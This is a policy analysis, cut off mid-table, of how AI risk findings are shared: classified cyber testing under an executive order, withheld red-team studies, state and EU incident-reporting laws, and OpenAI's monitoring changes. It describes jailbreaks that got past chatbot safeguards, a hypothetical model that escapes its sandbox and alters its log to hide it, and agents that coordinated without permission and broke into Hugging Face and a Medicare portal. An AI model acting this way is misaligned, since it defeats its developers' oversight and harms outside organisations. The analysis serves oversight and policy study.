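Restricted Data rules make it hard for a company to find out how dangerous its own model is. If the model gives a plausible answer about weapon design, the engineers cannot tell whether it is right, and a scientist with a security clearance might disclose a secret by confirming it. When OpenAI released o3-mini in January 2025, it acknowledged that it had tested the model's nuclear knowledge using only unclassified information, which limited its assessment of some steps in making a weapon.

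Starting in 2024, Anthropic let the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, test its Claude models in a Top Secret environment. The agency then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear power or medicine. Much like a tear line, the list was written at a classification level that Anthropic's technical staff could see. Anthropic used it to build an automatic filter. In August 2025, the company reported that in a preliminary test on a few hundred artificial prompts, the filter caught about 95 percent of the dangerous ones and flagged none of the harmless ones.

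Like the engineers at Oak Ridge in the 1940s, the company therefore received information it could use without learning how to build a bomb. Outsiders cannot check what Claude knew or whether the list covers the worst cases, but the company, which was the main decision-maker, did receive a remedy.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Cyberattacks are a harder case because thousands of hospitals, banks and utilities have to defend themselves. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

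The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. This wording leaves some doubt about whether he only sets the threshold or also decides which models cross it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu assumes he does both.

Under the order, the agencies share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order does not define this phrase, although it largely determines who receives a warning. It sets no deadline for sharing and gives developers no legally enforceable right to the results. Unlike the ORCON rules, it does not require the agencies to give written reasons when they refuse to share an assessment.

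It is also unclear who decides what is appropriate. In a letter from his office (2026), Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, understood the order to leave the choice to the NSA's director, but the order's text assigns the sharing to the departments jointly.

Taking part is voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model still under development is covered, and can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". These are organisations that receive the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Under the order, the 30 days run up to the release to partners, which comes before the public release, although some news reports describe them as running up to the public release.

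The order rules out any mandatory licence, so the agencies cannot use it to block a release. If they find a serious danger, it is up to the developer to act, so the test achieves little unless someone tells the company. The government does have other powers. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* notes that the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models.

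The classified benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a finding that a model could help someone make a biological weapon would have to come from a different test.

### The halt to public evaluations

By May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian agency in the Commerce Department, had run more than 40 evaluations of AI models, some of them unreleased, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. That month CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allowed testing in classified environments. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reports that CAISI would study versions with their safeguards reduced or removed.

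About a week after President Trump signed the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. This account comes from unnamed people quoted in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. CAISI kept testing models and working with other agencies, so the government still had access to its assessments after outside readers lost it. The White House had already told CAISI to take down the May announcement.

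Budd wrote to Cairncross and the President's science adviser on 26 June. He supported the NSA's role and called its expertise critical, but asked the two officials to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He cited CAISI's public reports on security vulnerabilities in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anyone can download those models, so a classified briefing cannot warn the large and unknown group of people who use them.

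The halt was still in force in November. By then CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and had no permanent leader. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*). Some critics feared that officials would soften the centre's findings to suit the technology industry, while others thought being closer to the President might bring it more money and attention. The centre's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

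The centre still publishes general advice that AI developers can read, but not its findings about particular models. In October, ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* described voluntary guidance that the centre had written with the NSA and CISA.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or reveal who took part. Sam Altman volunteered that OpenAI had submitted Astra and called the process "productive".

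The group Protect Democracy sued on 1 September to obtain the framework, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies, as *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains. The first release of records ran to 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

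On 30 October the government refused to release another 30 records, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). Bot Mutiny is a little-known site, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported that officials had declined to produce key documents. The government had to list what it was withholding, so outsiders now know that the framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July.

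Another 28 of the records are messages to AI companies naming the trusted partners cleared for early access to a model. The government withheld them partly on national security grounds and partly because the names came from companies' confidential customer lists. Publishing the names might hurt a company's business or show a thief where to look for an unreleased model. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on whether these reasons are valid.

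Testing remained voluntary in the autumn. Officials discussed it at a White House meeting with the President's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. The task force was created on 4 October and must report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so its report is due around the start of February 2027.

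### Why a government might keep its tests secret

A published test shows attackers which techniques the government looks for and which it may overlook. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026), Merve Hickok, a critic of the order, accepts this reason for classifying the benchmark. Secrecy also keeps the test useful, because a developer that has the questions could train a model to pass without making it safer.

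Test results can also be dangerous to disclose. Disclosing that a certain model is unusually good at breaking into hospital networks would show criminals which model to steal or misuse, even without any technical details. Bostrom calls this kind of risk an attention hazard.

Cleared officials may also learn more than any public report would contain. Companies risk less by handing over an unreleased model, or one without safeguards, if testers must keep what they learn confidential. The order allows for this by making government access subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. Publishing the results would inform the public, but if it led companies to withdraw from a voluntary scheme, the government could no longer run the tests.

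The Semafor column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the framework is mainly useful for giving the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, for attack as well as defence. Its author also doubts that the secrecy hides much, since private companies know more about AI safety than the government does.

However, software flaws are also useful for attack, which creates a conflict of interest like the one the NSA faced over the Windows flaw behind the WannaCry attack. If a classified test shows that a model can find many such flaws, the agency has reasons both to warn the manufacturers and to wait. The order doesn't specify which should come first, although it sets up a separate clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute fixes.

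### Who is inside the circle

The table shows what the published order provides for each group. The secret framework may give some of them more.

| Group | What the order provides | What could keep a result from them |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies responsible for the testing | The classified assessments | Need-to-know within and between agencies |
| The developer of the model | Its assessment, "as appropriate" | Officials' discretion; too few cleared staff |
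| Rival developers | Possibly some assessments, "as appropriate" | The same discretion; confidentiality promised to the first company |
| Trusted partners | Early access to the model | No stated right to the assessment |
| Other infrastructure operators | Software repairs, and access to some models where appropriate | Most staff have no clearance |
| Congress | No report | Members must know what to ask for |
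| Allied governments' testing institutes | No stated role | Markings such as NOFORN |
| The public | No report | Classification and commercial confidentiality |

Even the developer may have trouble using a classified result. If only three cleared employees can read an assessment, they may know that the model is dangerous but be unable to tell the engineers which behaviour to fix. The nuclear agency avoided this problem by writing its list for the people who would build the filter. Officials could also write cyber results for the engineers who need them, though the published order does not require it.

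A software patch may be more useful to a hospital than a test score, because it fixes a flaw without anyone having to explain who found it. But the hospital would not learn from a patch for one flaw that attackers may soon find flaws much faster. A manager who knew that might pay for better backups or install updates in days instead of months. The government could give this warning without naming a model or describing an attack.

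Congress has received some secret warnings from AI companies themselves. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on their new models in separate classified sessions, according to Anews, citing Axios. The companies described their own products, so the staff did not necessarily hear what government testers had found. Members also watched a demonstration of models with their safeguards disabled, which one member, August Pfluger, called "very scary". A classified session can convince lawmakers of a danger, but they cannot repeat the secret details to voters or to colleagues without clearance.

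Foreign institutes may be able to issue warnings independently. In late 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and published their findings. If the British institute tests a model under its own agreement with the developer, American classification of a separate test does not automatically prevent the British institute from issuing a warning. But it would not be free to share any part of its report that relied on American secrets.

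### What the critics would make public

Most of the critics accept some secrecy. Homeland Security News Wire agrees that the government should hide details that would help someone carry out an attack. But it objects to hiding the definition of a covered model and the criteria for judging one, both of which it considers relatively safe to release.

This distinction is harder to apply than it looks. Attackers learn very little from a published criterion such as "can take over a company's network without human help", but if the criterion is a score on a list of particular attacks, they could learn a lot from the published list.

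Hickok criticises the order for weak oversight. It requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives the Government Accountability Office (GAO) no role. Smaller companies and outside researchers cannot tell whether officials apply the threshold consistently, and an agency that treated a favoured company leniently would be hard to catch.

The NSA may both set the standard and apply it, with nobody outside the agency to notice a mistake. To address this while keeping the test secret, Liu proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, whose staff already do secret work and whose contracts restrict them from taking money from AI developers. She also proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

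A second testing team would probably catch some dangerous models that the first missed, but fewer if both relied on the same benchmark. Its work would also take time, which is scarce if the government has only 30 days.

### A report that withheld only the dangerous parts

The GAO showed in November 2026 that an agency can publish a frightening result without publishing the method. In the spring, its investigators had secretly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. They randomly assigned two to a bombing scenario and two to an attack on the electrical grid, according to MeriTalk. All four at first refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got past these defences and obtained usable information from each in under 12 hours.

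The GAO concluded that the resulting plans were largely viable, although the investigators had added information from outside sources and their own experience. It withheld the prompts, the techniques for bypassing the safeguards and the recipes for the attacks. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that the GAO also left out which product produced which plan.

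Developers received more detail than the public did. OpenAI had enough to review the requests with its newer Astra model and check whether the failures had been fixed. It reported that Astra refused the prompts behind three answers that had broken OpenAI's policies. Readers of the report learned only that the safeguards on all four products had failed.

The omissions make the findings harder to judge. Anthropic objected that the GAO had not measured how much someone could have learned without AI, so the test could not show how much the products added. The GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare the products. Readers cannot repeat the test, but they know its size and main limits.

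The report also reached someone with power to act, Senator Maggie Hassan, who had asked for the audit. She was about to become chair of the Senate's homeland security committee and promised an early hearing on AI risks. But the report was slow to come out. The GAO dated it 16 October and released it on 18 November, months after the tests, and by then all four companies could reply that they had improved their products.

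The White House disclosed much less about a different risk on 3 December. It repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A bank could use that assessment to decide against an emergency replacement of its encryption, but it would have more trouble planning for next year because the wording does not rule out a later or narrower threat.

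### A study that NIST did not publish

Officials can also hold back a warning without classifying it. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, as part of a NIST programme. They found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which relays a WIRED investigation. For example, Meta's Llama model gave information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian or Gujarati.

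NIST never published the finished report. People familiar with the matter told WIRED NIST withheld it to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. One participant suspected that the subject of diversity had made the report unwelcome, and another theory was that the government had shifted its focus to weapons of mass destruction. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment, so the evidence about the motive comes from anonymous accounts. A former NIST employee said publishing such work had also been very difficult under President Biden.

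NIST could in principle have had a security reason not to publish, because a full list of 139 methods would help attackers. But it could have left out the working prompts, as the GAO did, and still warned other developers that safeguards might fail in less common languages. Companies whose systems the researchers attacked had representatives at the exercise and could have learned of their own weaknesses there, but their rivals had no such opportunity.

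Organisations that rely on NIST's advice also missed a warning about that advice. The researchers had used NIST's guide to the risks of generative AI and reportedly found some of its categories too vague to use, a criticism that would not have helped an attacker.

People who hold a classified report can challenge its marking, but this option does not exist when an agency leaves an unclassified report unpublished.

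## Laws that require AI incidents to be reported

Laws in California, New York and the European Union require AI developers to report certain incidents to a specified office by a set deadline. An incident report describes an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, or acted outside its authorised limits. The laws also limit what the receiving office may do with a report, so they are distribution rules as well as safety rules.

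### The three sets of duties

California's governor signed *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, in September 2025. It applies to "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations, and adds duties for "large" ones with annual revenue above $500 million. Much of the wording in New York's RAISE Act comes from SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The reporting rules are in the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

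*Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets fixed deadlines for these reports. Signing the code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow it must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

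| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: Article 55 and the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "critical safety incident" | The same, including one the developer reasonably believes has happened | A "serious incident" that the model directly or indirectly led to, or probably did |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
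| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| Who may receive it next | The legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies | Other government bodies | Authorities bound by the Act's confidentiality rules |
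| Public release | Exempt from records requests; anonymised totals every year from 2027 | Exempt from records requests; anonymised totals every year from 2028 | Confidential; no yearly summary required |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025 |

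In early December 2026, only the Californian and EU reporting duties were in force. The European Commission could not enforce the EU duties until 2 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

Both states can fine only large developers for failing to report, although smaller frontier developers must report too. If a company thinks officials have a 10 percent chance of discovering an incident it keeps quiet, California's maximum fine would cost it $100,000 on average, while the EU's maximum fine would cost a company with €10 billion in turnover €30 million. A large company might therefore worry less about California's fine than about how customers would react to the incident.

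New York's 72-hour deadline was negotiated. Governor Hochul had proposed California's 15 days, and only for incidents that had definitely taken place, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The "reasonable belief" wording matters as much as the shorter deadline, because a company cannot delay its report by putting off a decision about whether an incident occurred.

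California and New York may both accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of their own if the federal rule is at least as strict. New York would still require a copy of each report at the same time as the federal government receives it. California would not, so its emergency office could stop receiving reports.

### What counts as an incident

California and New York define a critical safety incident as any of four events:

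- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

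A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

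Only the last of the four events can trigger a report before anyone suffers harm. If a thief copies a model's weights but has not yet hurt anyone, neither state's law requires a report of the theft, although that is when a warning would be most useful. The European code treats the theft as a serious cybersecurity breach, which the developer must report within five days.

The code's other deadlines are two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Each deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved.

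The code also requires more detail than California does. A developer filling in California's form gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The developer may amend the report later but doesn't have to. A company that follows the code must describe the chain of events in its first report, send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must analyse the root cause, including any safeguards that failed. An official who reads only California's form might learn that a model deceived its developer but not which control it defeated.

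### A model that escapes its limits and damages nothing

Suppose a large developer is testing an unreleased model's programming ability on computers with no internet access. On Monday 1 March 2027, staff notice that the model has found a way online and read some public web pages. They disconnect it, and it has damaged nothing. At noon on Wednesday 3 March, an engineer discovers that the model altered its activity log to hide what it did. On Friday 12 March, a committee concludes that this was a critical safety incident.

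Monday's facts alone do not require an incident report in either state, because nobody was hurt and nobody yet knows of any deception. Wednesday's discovery could change that. The model deceived its developer during a test of something else, so the exception for tests designed to provoke deception does not apply. But the event must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does. One company might decide that reading web pages is no evidence of a danger to 50 lives, while another might decide that hiding an escape is evidence that the model can evade control.

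The table shows who must hear of the event. The last column assumes the developer accepts that it demonstrated a greater catastrophic risk.

| Law | If the model only went online | If it also altered the log |
|---|---|---|
| California | No incident report | The Office of Emergency Services, by 18 March; or by 27 March if "discovery" means the committee's conclusion |
| New York | No incident report | The new state office, by noon on Saturday 6 March, if Wednesday's facts supported a reasonable belief |
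| EU, model never placed on the market | Probably nobody | Probably nobody |
| EU, test version of a model already on the market | Possibly the AI Office, through an updated risk report | The same |

The 24-hour deadline does not apply because the incident poses no imminent danger to life. New York's deadline could expire before the committee first meets, so within three days the engineer's discovery must reach whoever files reports. If the project is a closed compartment, that person may not know the project exists. The bill does not specify whether a developer has "learned" something when only one of its engineers knows it.

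The two state offices might also learn of the event later, through summaries from large developers. These developers must summarize any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use and send the summary to the offices, normally every three months. California lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York the state office must agree to it. The summaries need not list each incident behind an assessment.

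California lets only staff with a "specific need to know" see these summaries. Its law expressly allows officials to forward incident reports and employees' reports, but does not mention forwarding the summaries. A state cybersecurity specialist who could recognise the escape method might therefore never see the summary that mentions it. New York restricts access in similar terms but lets its office pass the summaries to other government bodies.

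In Europe, the code would treat the event as a near miss, meaning a serious incident could have happened but did not. A near miss doesn't require an incident report, but it can be a reason to update the Model Report, the document in which a company explains a model's risks to the AI Office. The company should complete the update within "a reasonable amount of time" and give the office access within five business days of approving it. A near miss involving a similar unreleased model can also be a reason to update a released model's report.

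None of these laws requires the company to tell other developers or the public about the escape.

### Models that never reach the European market

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports a gap in the European rules: Article 55 duties begin when a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI never did so with the research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

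The legal text strongly supports this reading. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the duties should apply once a model is on the market.

However, a company can place a model on the market without selling it. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, considers it an open question whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. His most persuasive argument for coverage has three steps:

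1. Companies usually build their internal models into larger AI systems, with tools and permissions to act.
2. The Act treats a company's own use of an AI system in the EU as putting it into service.
3. Under Recital 97, a company that builds its own model into a system and puts the system into service has placed the model on the market.

The same recital limits this argument by exempting models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General FAQ* likewise extends the duties to internal processes that are essential to such a product or service, or that affect people's rights in the EU.

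A company would probably have to report a serious incident involving an unreleased model if it used the model to run part of its public service, but probably not if it only tested the model in a laboratory. The duty to report is less clear if the company uses the model to help design its next one, because that research could be essential to a future product, but the company could also describe it as development work.

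The code requires companies to track and report incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which might cover incidents that occur while a company is developing a model it later releases. That requirement is hard to apply to a model that never reaches the market, because a voluntary code cannot widen the Act's definition of a model. The Next Web is therefore probably right about models used only for research, but the gap is narrower for models that companies also use in their business.

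California's SB 53 covers unreleased models because it defines a frontier model by computing power, not by whether it has been released. The law's reporting form includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use. For unreleased models, the obstacle to reporting is the law's high threshold of harm or catastrophic risk.

### Protection for employees who report

The authorities may depend on a company's employees to report incidents that the company misses or conceals. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports certain dangers or violations, and from making rules or contracts that prevent such reports. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's transparency and reporting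 rules.

The law protects covered employees who report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, their superiors, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Its list of recipients omits the Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, though anyone can report an incident to that office. California's general whistleblower law also protects employees who report suspected violations of law to a government agency.

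Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. An employee who uses it in good faith receives monthly updates on the investigation. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in the report. This gives directors a second source of information, which Helen Toner says OpenAI's board lacked in 2023. But a report made just after a quarterly update could take three months to reach them, and in an eight-person project, colleagues may easily guess who wrote an anonymous complaint.

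An employee who sues over retaliation must show that their report contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. A court can order the company to stop the action while the case continues, and can award legal fees to an employee who wins.

These protections cover only the few employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A network engineer at the company who notices that a model has escaped may not qualify, and an outside evaluator may not either. The definition of a covered employee does not mention former employees. Staff it leaves out can still use the general whistleblower law, but that law mainly covers violations, so it helps them less when they report a danger that breaks no rule.

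New York's amending bill has no whistleblower section. The original proposal would have stopped companies from firing employees who flag risks, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The state's general labour law still protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The European code lists non-retaliation as an example of a healthy risk culture, which is weaker than giving employees a right to it.

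A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect more people. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would cover employees and independent contractors who report AI security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law or serious dangers to the public. Employers could not use contracts to waive these protections. Congress had not passed the bill by the end of 2025.

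### Employees bound by secrecy

California's SB 53 forbids a company to use a contract, including a confidentiality agreement, to stop a covered employee from reporting to the protected recipients. A 2016 federal law also protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. Neither law protects an employee who gives the secret to a journalist or a rival's safety team, so a confidentiality agreement can still prevent those disclosures.

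Classification is a much stronger barrier. Federal law overrides SB 53, as do federal contract terms that strictly conflict with it. A state law cannot permit someone to show classified information to an uncleared official. Suppose an employee with a security clearance reads a classified government assessment of their company's model and believes managers are ignoring it. The employee cannot send the details to the Attorney General's staff unless those staff have clearance and a need to know. Typing the details into the company's anonymous channel would probably be a security breach.

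The employee could go to a cleared superior or a federal inspector general. They might also tell an uncleared director that a serious concern exists without describing it, much as Michael Atkinson told Congress in 2019 that the Ukraine complaint existed without revealing its contents. Telling the director works only if the assessment's existence is not itself secret.

Federal law protects employees of government contractors who tell an inspector general or Congress about a substantial danger to public safety. It doesn't protect employees of intelligence agencies' contractors when they disclose information about intelligence agencies' activities, though a separate law does if they use approved channels. A company that voluntarily lets the NSA test its model may not be a contractor, so its employees could fall outside both laws. A classified finding could therefore reach people who know how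 to fix the problem but have no clearly protected way to complain if it isn't fixed.

### Who learns from a confidential report

The California Legislature justified keeping incident reports confidential by finding that their release could endanger the public or make it harder to respond to an incident. A report on how a model escaped could show attackers a weakness to exploit, and other companies may have the same one. Developers may also write more frankly if they know that rivals, reporters and opposing lawyers cannot request their reports.

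How candid companies are also depends on what the recipient of a report can do to them. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. None of the three AI laws gives companies protection comparable to the limited immunity that pilots receive for reporting to NASA. The European AI Office is part of the Commission, which can fine companies, and New York's office must consider sending reports to the Attorney General, who can sue them.

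The strongest argument against this confidentiality is that other developers may repeat the mistake, as the operators at Three Mile Island repeated one made at Davis-Besse. Under SB 53, another developer might learn only from the annual report, up to a year later, that California received, say, three incident reports and that two involved internal use. Those totals would not help it find a hole in its own test environment.

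According to The Next Web, Hugging Face chief executive Clem Delangue wants a law requiring companies to publish traces of what engineers asked their AI agents to do and what the agents did. Outsiders could then check a company's account and look for the same behaviour elsewhere. But a full trace might contain passwords or a working attack, which the company would have to remove, and readers would have to trust the company's choice of what to remove.

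It is possible to share a lesson without publishing the whole report, as NASA's anonymised pilot reports and the timed disclosure of software flaws show. An AI regulator could privately warn developers that models had escaped through a certain kind of network connection, without naming the company involved. Anonymity would protect a company less than it protects a pilot, because there are so few frontier developers that rivals might guess which one had the incident.

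*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine safety-critical industries to compare ways of organising incident reporting. It does not cover incidents in which outsiders compromise an AI system, where publishing details is especially risky.

New York has the clearest power to try private warnings. Its office may consider new rules on information after an incident and on "sharing plans and protocols". These rules could require a company to send other developers a short technical warning. SB 53 gives California's emergency office no similar power, and it lets officials forward reports only within government.

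## How warnings travelled in the AI incidents of 2026

Two incidents from the summer of 2026 are documented well enough to trace a warning from one person to the next. Both involved OpenAI's agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. During training and testing, agents got around their restrictions and entered other organisations' computer systems in search of answers. The warning that might have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face had to pass between people within OpenAI, while the warning about an Australian health portal had to go from OpenAI to a government.

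### What OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face break-in

The dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and its shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, both published on 26 August 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Who had the information | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | Saw an agent exchanging messages without permission, and agents using the internet when they should not have |
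| 27 June | On-call response staff | Traced a monitoring alert to a cybersecurity test and advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Leaders of the incident response | Dealt with a compromised software service, unaware of the agents' message exchange or its significance |
| 7 July | OpenAI | Resumed cybersecurity tests |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Announced that an intruder had broken into its systems |
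| 17 July | OpenAI | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security staff | Began investigating a new alert, with no sign yet of a link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Both companies | Compared findings and made the link |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Told the public |

The agents first got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, more than six weeks after the internal team's observation and two weeks after the June alert. OpenAI does not identify the team or say whom the team told.

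The June alert is harder to explain than the May observation, because the warning reached people whose job was to respond to incidents but not the people in charge of the next response. According to the technical report, the staff who investigated the alert found that agents were using a shared software service to exchange messages. Eight days later, the leaders responsible for incident detection and response did not know about those exchanges.

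OpenAI gives no reason for the advice to let the run continue. The test required agents to find and exploit weaknesses in software, so an alert about agents probing a network may have looked like a sign that the test was working. Challenger's managers came to accept damaged O-rings in a similar way.

On 5 July the responders had a more familiar problem, an outage with clear signs that someone had taken control of a service. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' access and rebuilt it. The next day they reported the flaw to the software's maker. OpenAI could evidently pass on a warning within a day when the problem fitted an established routine. But the routine for a compromised service did not require anyone to ask why agents that were supposed to work alone were cooperating. Rebuilding the service also happened to erase the agents' messages.

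Better communication might not have prevented the break-in. The agents got back onto the internet on 8 July through a flaw that nobody at OpenAI knew about, so fixing every known flaw would not have stopped them. But if leaders had known that agents had been sharing methods since May, they would have had a strong reason to keep the tests suspended. The agents entered Hugging Face's systems four days after the tests resumed, so extending the pause by a week would have changed the sequence of events.

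Hugging Face's public announcement then helped OpenAI to identify its own agents as the intruders. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had left behind, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after an investigation that also found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face found the server name, so it is unclear whether a fuller conversation on 17 July could have helped the companies identify the agents three days earlier.

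### OpenAI's changes to incident response

OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the shorter account that they "should have". In the shorter account, it also acknowledged that weaknesses in how it escalated early signs of misalignment (behaviour its developers did not intend) had contributed to the incident.

The company plans to respond to safety, security and alignment problems through one process. The process will define which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who can stop a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart. If it works as planned, an observation like the one in May would go to a named group with authority to act.

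OpenAI also now uses AI systems to monitor the reasoning that models write out as they work, and the most serious alerts go to someone on duty at any hour. If the people who receive an alert cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule, staff would need a reason to continue a run like the one on 27 June, which continued because nobody saw a need to stop it.

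This rule interrupts harmless work. If there are 100 false alerts for every real one, and staff can rule out 80 of the false ones within half an hour, they would pause 20 harmless runs for each dangerous one. That may be acceptable for an experiment that can restart the next morning. But if pauses become a nuisance, staff may start to dismiss alerts too quickly, and the 30-minute limit encourages them to decide fast.

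OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, this was a test on a known case, and the company had already used lessons from the incident to improve how its monitors recognise such behaviour. The monitoring may be less effective if the next incident looks different.

### The Australian Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It reached some files that were not public. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor".

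The route of this warning is unusually well documented because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages on 23 November, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. The table uses the timeline that Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, compiled from these records.

| Stage, in Australian time | Length | Whose delay |
|---|---|---|
| From the break-in on 19 June until OpenAI had documented it, by 12 August | Up to 54 days | OpenAI had not noticed; nor had the agency |
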